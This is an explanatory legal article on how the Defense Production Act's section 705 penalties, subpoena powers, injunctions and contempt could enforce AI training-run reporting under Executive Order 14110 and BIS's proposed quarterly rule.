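# Defense Production Act penalties and the enforcement of AI training-run reporting

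## The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 and the law behind it

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct, finance and survey industry for national defense. President Joe Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require training-run reports, in which a developer notifies the government that it is training, or plans to train, a very large AI model using more than a set amount of computation. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose.

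An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, and it cannot create a crime because only Congress can do that. Any punishment for a company that ignored the reporting duty therefore had to come from the DPA, which makes willful refusal a crime with a stated maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the DPA provision behind it remained law.

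### The Defense Production Act and section 705

The DPA originally had seven titles, and three survive (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Title I, the best known, lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked the DPA during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to give vaccine-related contracts priority. Title III provides money, such as loans, purchase commitments and subsidies, to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII, which *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes as a mixed collection of definitions and further powers, includes the power to collect information from industry. The AI order used only that power and did not tell any company to build a model, sell one to the government or stop training one.

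Section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information from "any person" by regulation, by subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony) "or otherwise". The President may require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to carrying out the DPA, but the President has discretion to decide what qualifies. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the Commerce Department, uses this power to run industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires to companies.

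Before anyone uses the power, Congress requires a competent authority to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and the government to have assurance that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish what it supplied unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this confidentiality rule faces the same stated maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to report.

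The penalty clause covers a person who willfully fails to do something required by section 705 or by any rule, regulation or order under it. "Willfully" means, roughly, on purpose and knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Congress last changed the maximum fine in 1992, raising it from $1,000 to $10,000. Section 706 lets the government ask a court to order compliance.

### What the order required

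Section 4.2(a) of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To qualify, a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception.

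Developers had to report on an ongoing basis about their current and planned training, including its physical and digital security. They had to disclose who owned and possessed the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and describe what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such testing, the reports had to include any tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

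The other duty applied to any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a group of linked machines able to work on one training job. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This gave the government a second way to get the same information, since a developer that did not report a planned model might still need a cluster that someone had to report.

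The order set thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. They were based on the number of operations used to train a model, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes an enormous number of operations because the computer repeatedly passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target and slightly adjusts the weights. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

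A cluster had to be reported if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training, sat in a single data center and had internal network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a training run. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so an actual run would take longer. A cluster with a tenth of that capacity did not have to be reported, but at full speed it could complete a reportable training run in under four months, and only the developer's own report would have revealed the run.

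Section 4.2(c) of the order separately addressed foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train large models. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the DPA's penalties did not apply to it.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Executive Order 13603, from 2012, delegated the President's powers under section 705 to the Commerce Department, which delegated them to BIS. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan for a DPA survey at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Executive Order 14110's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question.

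The survey was mandatory under section 705, and a White House fact sheet that month said agencies had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called it a "pilot survey". Both descriptions are fair, since the survey was binding but was only a single questionnaire, while the order called for information on an ongoing basis.

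BIS published a proposed regulation on 11 September 2024 that would have made the duty continuous (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS to say whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. These notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct a filing that BIS found incomplete. It would have seven days to clarify an answer if BIS asked, and could request more time to do so.

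A company that ended all reportable activity would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. The rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States.

BIS also raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the most common step in AI arithmetic, counts as two operations.

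The proposed rule also left unclear whether developers had to add up the computation from separate phases of training. The order's threshold referred to the total computation used to train a model, while the rule referred to a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. That definition covers both the long first phase of training and the later fine-tuning that shapes a model's behavior. Because the rule had no provision for adding the phases together, a developer whose phases each stayed under 10^26 operations, but together exceeded it, could have argued that it had nothing to report. Such doubts matter more under a criminal statute that punishes only willful failures than under a law that punishes every missed filing.

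Because the DPA concerns national defense, BIS had to explain why it needed details of commercial AI models. It pointed out that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. It argued that the defense industry would need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government had to know how many companies could build them. BIS said it needed safety results because the defense industry cannot depend on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an adversary can disable. It added that the country had to prepare for hostile states and other groups using such models to develop weapons.

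The expected burden was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the new reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. All or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the 10^26 threshold, so in practice the rule applied mainly to planned models and to computing clusters.

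The proposal added no penalty of its own. A company that willfully ignored the final rule would have committed the crime already defined in section 705. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, however, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal information request that does not display a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. BIS planned to use the number it already held for its industrial surveys.

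### Revocation

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024. That month, the Department of Commerce reported in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had notified it of test results, training plans and computing clusters. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House (2025) informed Congress of the revocation in March.

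BIS never made the rule final. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, which lists the official documents in the proceeding, contains the proposal and nothing after it. A proposed rule is not binding, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report with the government. The compulsory demand BIS made under section 4.2(a) was the January 2024 survey.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead asks developers to join a voluntary review of advanced models before wider release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not repeal section 705. While the DPA remains in force, a President could order another survey or restart the rule without new authority from Congress.

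### Fines, civil penalties and misdemeanors

Section 705 would back such a duty with a criminal fine, which a court can impose only after a conviction. Federal prosecutors must decide to bring the case and must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Many regulatory laws instead rely on civil penalties, which an agency or a court can impose without a criminal conviction, usually on proof that a violation more likely than not occurred. Some of these laws add a new penalty for each day the violation continues.

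Section 705 contains no civil penalty, so BIS cannot fine a company for a late report. A company that misses a deadline through carelessness has not committed the crime defined in the section. BIS also cannot take a company to court on its own authority, because the DPA gives the Attorney General control of all litigation.

Willful refusal to report is also a minor crime by federal standards. The maximum prison term under Section 705 is one year, which makes the offense a misdemeanor. A federal crime is a felony only if it carries more than a year.

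The maximum fine of $10,000 is small even compared with the cost of complying. If 15 companies had shared BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year equally, each would have spent about 333 hours on reporting, which at $30 an hour would cost about $10,000 in labor alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that a bill the House Committee on Financial Services approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. The other penalty, a year in prison, could apply only to the individuals responsible for a refusal. It is unclear whether either penalty could compel companies of this size to report.

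## What the crime requires and what a court could impose

To convict a company or an executive under section 705(c), the penalty clause, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant is a "person", that the law required a particular act, that the defendant did not perform it, and that the failure was willful. In a case about AI reporting, willfulness would probably be the hardest to prove.

### The person, the duty and the failure

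The DPA defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, other organized groups, and state and local governments. Under BIS's survey regulation (Federal Register, 2015), a group need not be commercial, so a university or a nonprofit AI laboratory also qualifies.

A company's duty to report began only when it received a BIS survey, because neither section 705(a) nor Executive Order 14110 itself required any developer to report. Section 702.4 of the regulation requires anyone who receives a survey to return a complete and adequate response by the date in the covering letter. A developer that BIS did not survey in January 2024 therefore broke no law by not reporting. The quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have closed this gap by requiring companies above the thresholds to report without first receiving a survey.

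In the proposal printed in the Federal Register (2024), BIS put the quarterly notices in a new section 702.7 but did not add that section to the regulation's penalty paragraph, section 702.5. That paragraph applies to people who fail to comply with section 702.4, which deals with surveys and other requests for information. A defense lawyer could have argued that an unsent notice fell outside the penalty paragraph. The argument would probably have failed, because section 705(c) applies to a breach of any regulation under that section, and an agency's omission of a cross-reference cannot narrow a crime that Congress defined.

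A company can easily fail to comply with the survey regulation. A response that gives only totals where BIS wanted specifics is noncompliant. Asking for more time does not suspend the deadline, and extensions generally last no more than two weeks. A confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse noncompliance. BIS may exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject of the survey, or has been in business for less than a year, which could include a new AI developer. The company has to request the exemption and should assume that the deadline applies until BIS grants it.

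Many companies could therefore fail to comply without meaning to. The word "willfully" keeps most of those failures out of criminal court.

### What "willfully" means

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan, who had no federal dealer's license, used other people to buy pistols in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. The evidence showed that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he had heard of the federal licensing requirement. The Court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove that he "acted with knowledge that his conduct was unlawful", but not that he knew which law he was breaking.

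The Court contrasted willful crimes with those that a person need only commit "knowingly", for which prosecutors usually have to prove only that the defendant knew the facts. Under the *Bryan* standard, proof that a company knew its training run had passed 10^26 operations would not be enough to convict it under section 705. Prosecutors would also have to prove that someone there knew it was unlawful to withhold the report.

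Some crimes require more than this. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew of the specific provision he had violated. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), it required proof that a man who split up cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement knew that splitting them was illegal. The Court explained in *Bryan* that both cases involved "highly technical statutes" that might otherwise catch people doing apparently innocent things.

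An AI developer would have a good argument for this stricter standard. Training a large model is lawful, and nobody would guess that passing a certain number of arithmetic operations creates a duty to report. The government could answer that the Court was worried about ordinary taxpayers, whereas BIS expected its rule to cover at most 15 wealthy technology companies with their own lawyers. Section 705 does not specify which standard applies.

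The meaning of "willfully" might depend on where the trial took place. Section 706 allows a prosecution in any district where part of the violation occurred, including a failure to act. For a company based in San Francisco, that would probably include a federal court in California, where the Ninth Circuit hears appeals. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Willfully*, a commentary for judges instructing juries, collects decisions that define the word differently for different crimes. For failing to pay employee payroll taxes, it means intentionally violating a known legal duty. For securities fraud, it is enough that the defendant knew the act was wrongful. The commentary offers no general definition and does not discuss section 705.

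The choice of standard would matter less for a survey than for a quarterly notice. The cover page of a BIS survey typically explains the legal duty to respond, and BIS's web page for a current survey, *Industrial Base Surveys*, reprints the regulation. A company that received these documents and decided not to answer could hardly claim it didn't know about the duty. The quarterly notices would have been due without any letter, so prosecutors would have needed other evidence that someone at the company had read the rule. The most revealing documents, the advice of the company's own lawyers, are usually privileged.

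### Late, incomplete and mistaken reports

Under either standard, most reporting failures would probably not be crimes. If a company misses the 15 April deadline because the employee who handled the filings has left, nobody chose to break the law. The same is true if a company accidentally omits a data center from an answer or miscalculates a total.

Several older decisions that the Court quoted in *Bryan* support this view. In *United States v. Murdock*, a 1933 tax case, the Court wrote that Congress did not intend to make someone a criminal for a "bona fide misunderstanding" about whether he had to file a return. In *Heikkinen v. United States* (1958), a man under a deportation order had not applied to another country to take him. The Court required evidence that he had a bad purpose or lacked a justifiable excuse before it would find his failure willful. The case is a useful comparison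 because the alleged crime was a failure to act, as not sending a report would be.

Deliberate ignorance is harder to excuse. In *Murdock*, the Court also noted that "willfully" is sometimes used for careless disregard of whether one has the right to act. The Court did not adopt that as the general test for crimes in *Bryan*. But if a company told its engineers not to count operations so that nobody would know whether a report was due, prosecutors could argue that it already knew enough to have acted willfully.

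Honest disagreements are most likely to be about how to count operations. Some are easy to resolve. Suppose a company counts each multiplication and addition pair as one operation and calculates that a training run used 6 × 10^25 operations. The proposed rule counts each pair as two, which brings the run to 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. If the company had read that part of the rule, it could not plausibly defend its own method. If nobody there had read it, the company was careless, which is not enough for a conviction.

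Other disputes have no clear answer, such as whether a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main phase of training and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning had to add the two. A company that had written down its reasoning before the deadline, or had asked BIS for its view, would be very hard to convict.

That defense would weaken if BIS then told the company to add the phases. The company could still honestly disagree, but a jury might see continued silence as defiance. The defense would also depend on what the company disagreed about. In *Cheek*, the Court held that an honest belief that the law does not require something is a defense, even if unreasonable, but that a belief that the law is unconstitutional is not. A developer that said "our model is below the threshold" would therefore be safer than one that said "the government has no power to ask". A developer could challenge the government's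 power in court, but it would risk prosecution if it ignored the demand in the meantime.

### Who could be charged

Prosecutors could charge the company, the individuals responsible, or both. A company is generally liable for a federal crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This is harder to apply in a large company, where knowledge is spread across many people. The engineers may know that a run has passed 10^26 operations but not that it must be reported, while the lawyers may know the rule but not the size of the run.

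In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to file currency reports after the trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew to determine what the bank knew. Other courts have been wary of that approach, and a prosecutor would much prefer to find one person who knew both the facts and the duty to report.

The survey goes to the company, so the company owes the response, not its executives. But 18 U.S.C. 2, the federal law on accomplices, treats anyone who orders or helps to commit a crime as if they had committed it themselves. A chief executive who told staff to ignore a survey could therefore be guilty, but one who merely ran the company while someone else made that decision would not be, because section 705 punishes willful conduct and does not make executives responsible for what their subordinates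 do.

The proposed quarterly rule was less clear about individuals. It covered people as well as organizations, so a literal reading might have included the engineers who operated the computers. BIS probably did not intend this, since it counted only companies when it estimated how many would exceed the thresholds.

### The missing civil penalty

Section 705 has no civil penalty, and BIS's proposed rule did not add one. Some descriptions of the rule misleadingly suggested that BIS could also impose civil penalties. The law firm Locke Lord's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, for example, warned that late answers could trigger "civil and/or criminal penalties".

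The mistake is understandable because section 702.5 of the regulation has paragraphs headed "Civil" and "Criminal", but the civil paragraph does not mention a fine. It lets BIS issue a subpoena for the missing information and lets the government ask a court to enforce it. A company that disobeyed the resulting court order could be fined for contempt, but that fine would punish disobedience to the court. BIS's introduction to the regulation accurately distinguishes between "a civil remedy and criminal penalties".

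The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) was more careful. It referred to civil and criminal "consequences" and gave compulsory process, meaning a subpoena, as an example. But like the regulation, it put the maximum fine at $10,000, which is probably too low.

### Why the maximum fine is probably $200,000

The maximum fine depends on both the $10,000 figure in section 705 and a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, which sets default maximum fines for federal crimes. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court may impose a fine up to the greatest of three amounts: the figure in the law that defines the crime, the default for that class of crime, or twice the financial gain or loss from the crime.

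The default maximum fine depends on the longest prison term the crime carries. Section 705 allows up to a year, which makes the offense a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind. If the offense does not cause a death, the default maximum is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization, ten and twenty times the figure in section 705.

Under section 3571(e), a lower fine set by the law defining the crime applies if that law exempts the crime from the general fines "by specific reference." The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* gives the same rule. Section 705 does not mention section 3571 or the general fines, so the higher general fines appear to apply.

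A company could still argue that the maximum fine is $10,000. The default fines have been in their present form since 1987, and Congress chose the $10,000 figure in a 1992 amendment, which would have accomplished nothing if the maximum was already $100,000 or $200,000. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a court might conclude that Congress meant the later, more specific figure to be the limit. The company could add that BIS's regulation still gives $10,000 as the maximum, and that courts resolve serious doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

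The history of the amendment weakens this objection. The same 1992 provision changed the spelling "subpena" to "subpoena" in section 705 and deleted an obsolete paragraph about the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, according to the U.S. Code. The provision looks like general tidying. It also brought section 705 into line with Title I of the DPA, where the equivalent crime has carried a $10,000 fine since 1950, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Nothing in the amended text suggests that Congress was trying to protect defendants from section 3571, which it could have done in a few words.

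The House bill would raise the figure in section 705 to $100,000, but an individual can apparently already be fined that much, and a company twice that. Unless the bill also exempted the crime from section 3571, it would change that figure without raising the maximum fine for anyone.

These amounts are upper limits, and the judge would set the actual fine. Under section 3572, the judge must consider factors including the defendant's financial resources, the need to take away any illegal gains, and whether the defendant could pass the cost on to customers. For an organization, the judge must also consider its size and whether it disciplined the people responsible. A very large company that had protected the executive responsible for a refusal could expect a fine near the maximum.

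### Twice the gain or loss

The remaining way to impose a higher fine has no fixed limit. If anyone profits from a crime, or if the crime causes a financial loss to someone other than the defendant, the court can impose a fine of up to twice the gross gain or loss. The Supreme Court has noted that courts used this provision to fine LG Display $400 million for a single antitrust offense and Siemens $448.5 million for two violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.

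A fine based on gain would be much harder to impose on a company that failed to report a training run. The gain has to come from the crime, which under section 705 is the failure to report. The training itself was legal. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the proposed rule required a company to get permission before training a model, so a developer that filed every report could have trained the same model and earned the same revenue. That revenue is therefore not a gain from failing to report.

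The obvious gain is the money a company saves by skipping the paperwork. Federal sentencing guidelines count cost savings as gain, but BIS's estimate of the reporting burden suggests that the amount would be small. To prove a larger gain, prosecutors might show, for example, that a company hid a failed safety test to avoid government scrutiny that would have delayed a profitable product. Even then, they would have to establish what the government would have done with the report and how much the delay would have cost.

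Proving a loss would be no easier. If criminals used an unreported model to attack a bank, the bank's losses would result directly from the attack. To connect those losses to the missing report, prosecutors would have to show that BIS would have received a warning, acted on it and prevented the attack. Section 3571(d) also lets a judge reject the gain-or-loss method if it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing.

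A jury would also have to be convinced of the amount, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012). Southern Union was a natural gas distributor whose subsidiary had stored liquid mercury without a permit in Rhode Island. The law allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of the violation. The indictment covered 762 days, which gave a maximum of $38.1 million, and the trial judge imposed a $6 million fine. But nobody had asked the jury to decide how long the violation lasted, and the company argued that the verdict established only one day, which would cap the fine at $50,000.

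The Supreme Court ruled for the company on the constitutional question. It had held in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that increases the maximum sentence. In *Southern Union* it applied this rule to fines and gave the amount of a defendant's gain or a victim's loss as examples of such facts. A Justice Department manual had already warned prosecutors that *Apprendi* could affect fines based on gain or loss.

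To get a fine above $200,000 for a missed report, prosecutors would therefore have to prove the gain or loss to a jury, unless the company admitted it in a guilty plea. A fine of up to $200,000 requires no such proof, because that default limit applies to any organization convicted of the crime.

### Several missed reports

Section 705 does not set a daily fine, so a report that is 100 days late is still one failure. The total rises only if prosecutors can charge separate failures. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2005), which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, notes that the maximum fine may increase when an organization is convicted of multiple counts. In its example, one fraud leads to three felony counts. At the default of $500,000 per felony, the maximum would be $1.5 million.

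The January 2024 survey was a single questionnaire, so ignoring it would probably have been one offense. Under the proposed rule, each quarterly notice had its own due date, so each missed notice would probably have been a separate offense. But a company had to list all its reportable activities in one notice, so leaving out three models in the same quarter would most naturally have been one offense.

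### Prison and probation

An executive convicted under section 705 can be sentenced to up to a year in prison on each count. A judge could in theory order the terms for several counts to run one after another, but terms imposed at the same time run together unless the court orders otherwise. The executive could also have to pay a fine personally, because section 3572(f) bars the company from paying it unless the court finds that state law expressly permits it.

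In addition to fining the company, a court could put it on probation for up to five years and supervise its conduct during that time. The judge might order the company to set up a compliance program, report regularly on its progress, and let an outside expert inspect its records. In *Southern Union*, the trial judge added a $12 million "community service obligation" to the $6 million fine.

Probation could matter more than the fine for a company that had refused to report. Every federal probation sentence includes a condition that the defendant commit no further crimes. If the company willfully missed another report, it would violate its probation as well as section 705, and the judge could resentence it for the original offense. Probation conditions must be reasonably related to the crime, so a judge could probably require a company to file its overdue reports, but would have much less basis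 for ordering it to stop training models.

### Lying to the government

Lying to BIS is a more serious crime than telling it nothing. A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully make a material false statement to a federal agency, meaning one that could influence the agency's decisions. The maximum prison term is generally five years. Because the crime is a felony, the default maximum fines rise to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization.

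Prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness, which, according to the Ninth Circuit commentary, means that the defendant acted deliberately, knowing both that the statement was untrue and that making it was unlawful. An honest mistake about the number of operations would therefore not be a crime under this law either.

Omitting information from a BIS survey can also lead to a false statement. The surveys typically end with a certification, in which a company official confirms that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. If the official knew that the company had left out a planned training run, the certification would be false. An omission that might have been a misdemeanor under section 705 could then lead to a felony charge against both the company and the official who signed.

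Section 1001 also covers anyone who conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". Simply failing to send a notice would probably not qualify. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a company that tried to hide a training run from BIS by splitting it into several on paper or moving it to a subsidiary under a false description.

A company that wanted to withhold information would therefore face a lower maximum penalty for refusing openly than for sending a false report. But a letter saying "we will not answer" is excellent evidence that the failure to report was willful.

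### An example: four missed notices

Suppose BIS had finalized its proposed rule. In March, a company decides to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Training begins in September and ends late the following January. The company should notify BIS on 15 April and 15 July, because it plans to start within six months, and on 15 October and 15 January, because the run is under way. It sends no notices, although its general counsel has read the rule and knows all four are due.

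The table shows the maximum fine if a jury convicts on four counts. For comparison, it also shows the maximum if the company had sent four notices falsely stating that it had nothing to report.

| Basis for the fine | One notice | Four notices |
|---|---|---|
| Missed notices: figure in section 705 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Missed notices: individual, under section 3571 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Missed notices: company, under section 3571 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
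| False notices: individual | $250,000 | $1 million |
| False notices: company | $500,000 | $2 million |

The gain-or-loss method would probably not raise the company's $800,000 maximum. Avoiding about 333 hours of paperwork at $30 an hour would have saved it about $10,000, and twice that is $20,000. The saved time would have to be worth more than $1,200 an hour for twice the savings to exceed $800,000. But if a jury found that one missed notice had let the company avoid a delay that would have cost it $5 million, the maximum fine for that count alone would be $10 million.

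The total also depends on what the company knew at each deadline. If the general counsel first learned of the rule in August, the company did not willfully miss the April and July dates. Prosecutors might argue that it should have sent the overdue notices once it learned of the rule, but the proposed rule did not explicitly require that. With only the October and January counts left, the company's maximum would fall to $400,000.

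A company that began to cooperate and then stopped could face more counts than one that never reported. Only a company that had sent a first notice would have to answer BIS's detailed questions, correct those answers for as long as they remained incomplete, and send quarterly confirmations once its reportable activity ended. Each willful failure to perform one of these duties could add a count.

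## Subpoenas, injunctions and contempt of court

A criminal fine punishes a company for withholding a report, but does not by itself make the company hand it over. To get the report, the government can ask a court to enforce a subpoena under section 705(a) or to issue an order under section 706(a). This option is the best reply to the claim that the DPA is too weak to make AI developers report. A company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt, and the DPA does not cap the fine a judge may impose for contempt. The government does not need a criminal conviction or proof that the company acted willfully.

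### Enforcing a subpoena

If a developer ignores a BIS survey, BIS may subpoena the missing information under the survey regulation, printed in the Federal Register. If the company still refuses, the government can apply to a federal district court in any district where the company is found, resides or does business. The judge can order the company to give testimony, produce documents, or both. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys the judge's order, because the subpoena comes from an agency and not from a court.

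The government does not have to prove much to get a court order enforcing a subpoena. In the Ninth Circuit case *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953), a Seattle car dealer let agents of the Office of Price Stabilization, which controlled prices under the DPA during the Korean War, inspect its records for about ten days. When the agents asked to microfilm the records, the dealer refused any further inspection, and the agency issued a subpoena the next day. The appeals court upheld an order to produce the records, holding that the agency did not need probable cause to believe that the dealer had broken the law. The demand had to be specific and relevant to the inquiry, but relevance was judged more loosely than at a trial, and inconvenience to the dealer was no defense.

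The dealer also argued that some of the records were irrelevant to whether it had broken the price rules. The court found this somewhat plausible but declined to interpret the rules before the government had the facts. An AI developer might get the same answer if it claimed that its training run was below 10^26 operations. An honest disagreement about how to add up the operations from each phase of training could protect it from conviction, but it would probably still have to produce the training logs.

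Section 705(a) allows a court to order testimony and documents, but a blank survey is neither. According to the regulation on the Bureau of Industry and Security website, a court could compel a company to submit the completed survey. The company could object that the regulation goes further than the Defense Production Act, but the government could avoid that argument by asking for existing documents that contain the answers and questioning an engineer about them under oath.

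Employees may refuse to answer because willful failure to report is a crime, and the Fifth Amendment protects individuals, though not corporations, from having to give testimony that could help convict them. Section 705 once gave witnesses immunity from prosecution in return for such testimony. Congress removed that provision in 1970, in the same act that created a general federal immunity law, according to the U.S. Code. Prosecutors can still use the general law to compel an executive to testify, but doing so makes the executive much harder to prosecute.

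### Asking a court to order compliance

Section 706(a) lets the government apply to a court, without first issuing a subpoena, whenever the President judges that someone has violated the DPA or is about to. The government can ask for an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. If a training-run report were missing, the injunction would order the company to file it. If a company announced in March that it would ignore the April deadline, the government could go to court that month.

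The Ninth Circuit's *Wockner v. United States* (1954) shows how broad section 706 is. The Office of Price Stabilization had sent another Seattle car dealer an "inspection authorization", a written demand to see records at his premises. Although the demand was not a subpoena, the court upheld an order enforcing it under section 706(b), which lets courts enforce any duty created by the DPA or its regulations. Filing the quarterly notices in BIS's proposed rule would have been such a duty, so the government could have sued directly over a missed notice.

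Carelessness would be no defense to a suit for an injunction. Under *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's DPA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, only a willful violation is a crime, but the government may seek an injunction against "any violation".

### Whether a judge has to agree

Section 706(a) provides that once the government shows a violation, an order "shall be granted without bond". Read literally, "shall" requires the judge to grant the order. A bond is money that a party seeking an early injunction normally deposits to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake.

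The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) dealt with almost identical words in the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942. Hecht ran a department store in Washington, D.C., with 107 departments. Investigators checked seven of them and found violations in every one, including about 3,700 sales above the legal price. The store had also left some 400 items out of the price statements it had to file. It had eight people working full time on price control when it made these mistakes, and it later increased that staff to 28. The trial judge found that the store had acted in good faith, and he refused an injunction because he thought it would not improve compliance. The court of appeals reversed, holding that a judge had to grant an injunction or other order once the government had proved violations.

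The Supreme Court disagreed. It pointed out that the law let judges grant an injunction "or other order", which implied a choice, and that courts had for centuries fitted such orders to the case before them. The Court expected Congress to say so unequivocally if it wanted to end that practice. It added that judges must use their discretion to serve the purposes of the law, and that they can still grant an injunction after a company has stopped its violations.

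Congress used nearly the same wording in the DPA six years later, presumably knowing how the Court had read it. In *United States of America v. Walter Gerbron, Inc* (1952), the Third Circuit applied *Hecht* to the DPA. The company admitted violating the DPA but said it had begun complying after a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can grant before trial. The trial judge made the injunction permanent anyway, and the appeals court found no abuse of discretion.

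The government would probably need a preliminary injunction to get a report while a model was still in training. In a recent labor case involving Starbucks, the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the traditional four-part test for preliminary injunctions "absent a clear command from Congress" (Skadden, *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard*, 2024). The labor law in that case allowed whatever relief a judge considered "just and proper", as SCOTUSblog reported. Section 706 uses stronger language, and the government could argue that "shall be granted" is a clear command, but that argument would be difficult to win after *Hecht*.

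The government would therefore probably have to show that it was likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favored an order, and that an order would serve the public interest. Its best evidence of harm would be that a report on a model's dangers is much less useful after the model's release. The company could reply that an early order would give the government everything it wanted before trial, because the disclosure could not be undone. But the company would struggle to show much hardship, since BIS expected reporting to take a few hundred hours and the DPA has a confidentiality rule. A developer that missed a notice by accident, then filed it and fixed its procedures, might persuade a judge to refuse an injunction, as Hecht did, but one that openly refused to report would have a much weaker case.

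### How contempt fines grow

A judge can punish someone for disobeying an order (criminal contempt) or pressure them to obey it (civil or coercive contempt). Coercive fines typically accrue by the day and stop when the person complies. The judge can impose them without a jury, though the order must be clear and the evidence of disobedience strong. In setting the amount, judges consider the harm that continued refusal would cause, how much pressure is likely to work, and what the party can afford. They can also detain an executive who can comply but refuses.

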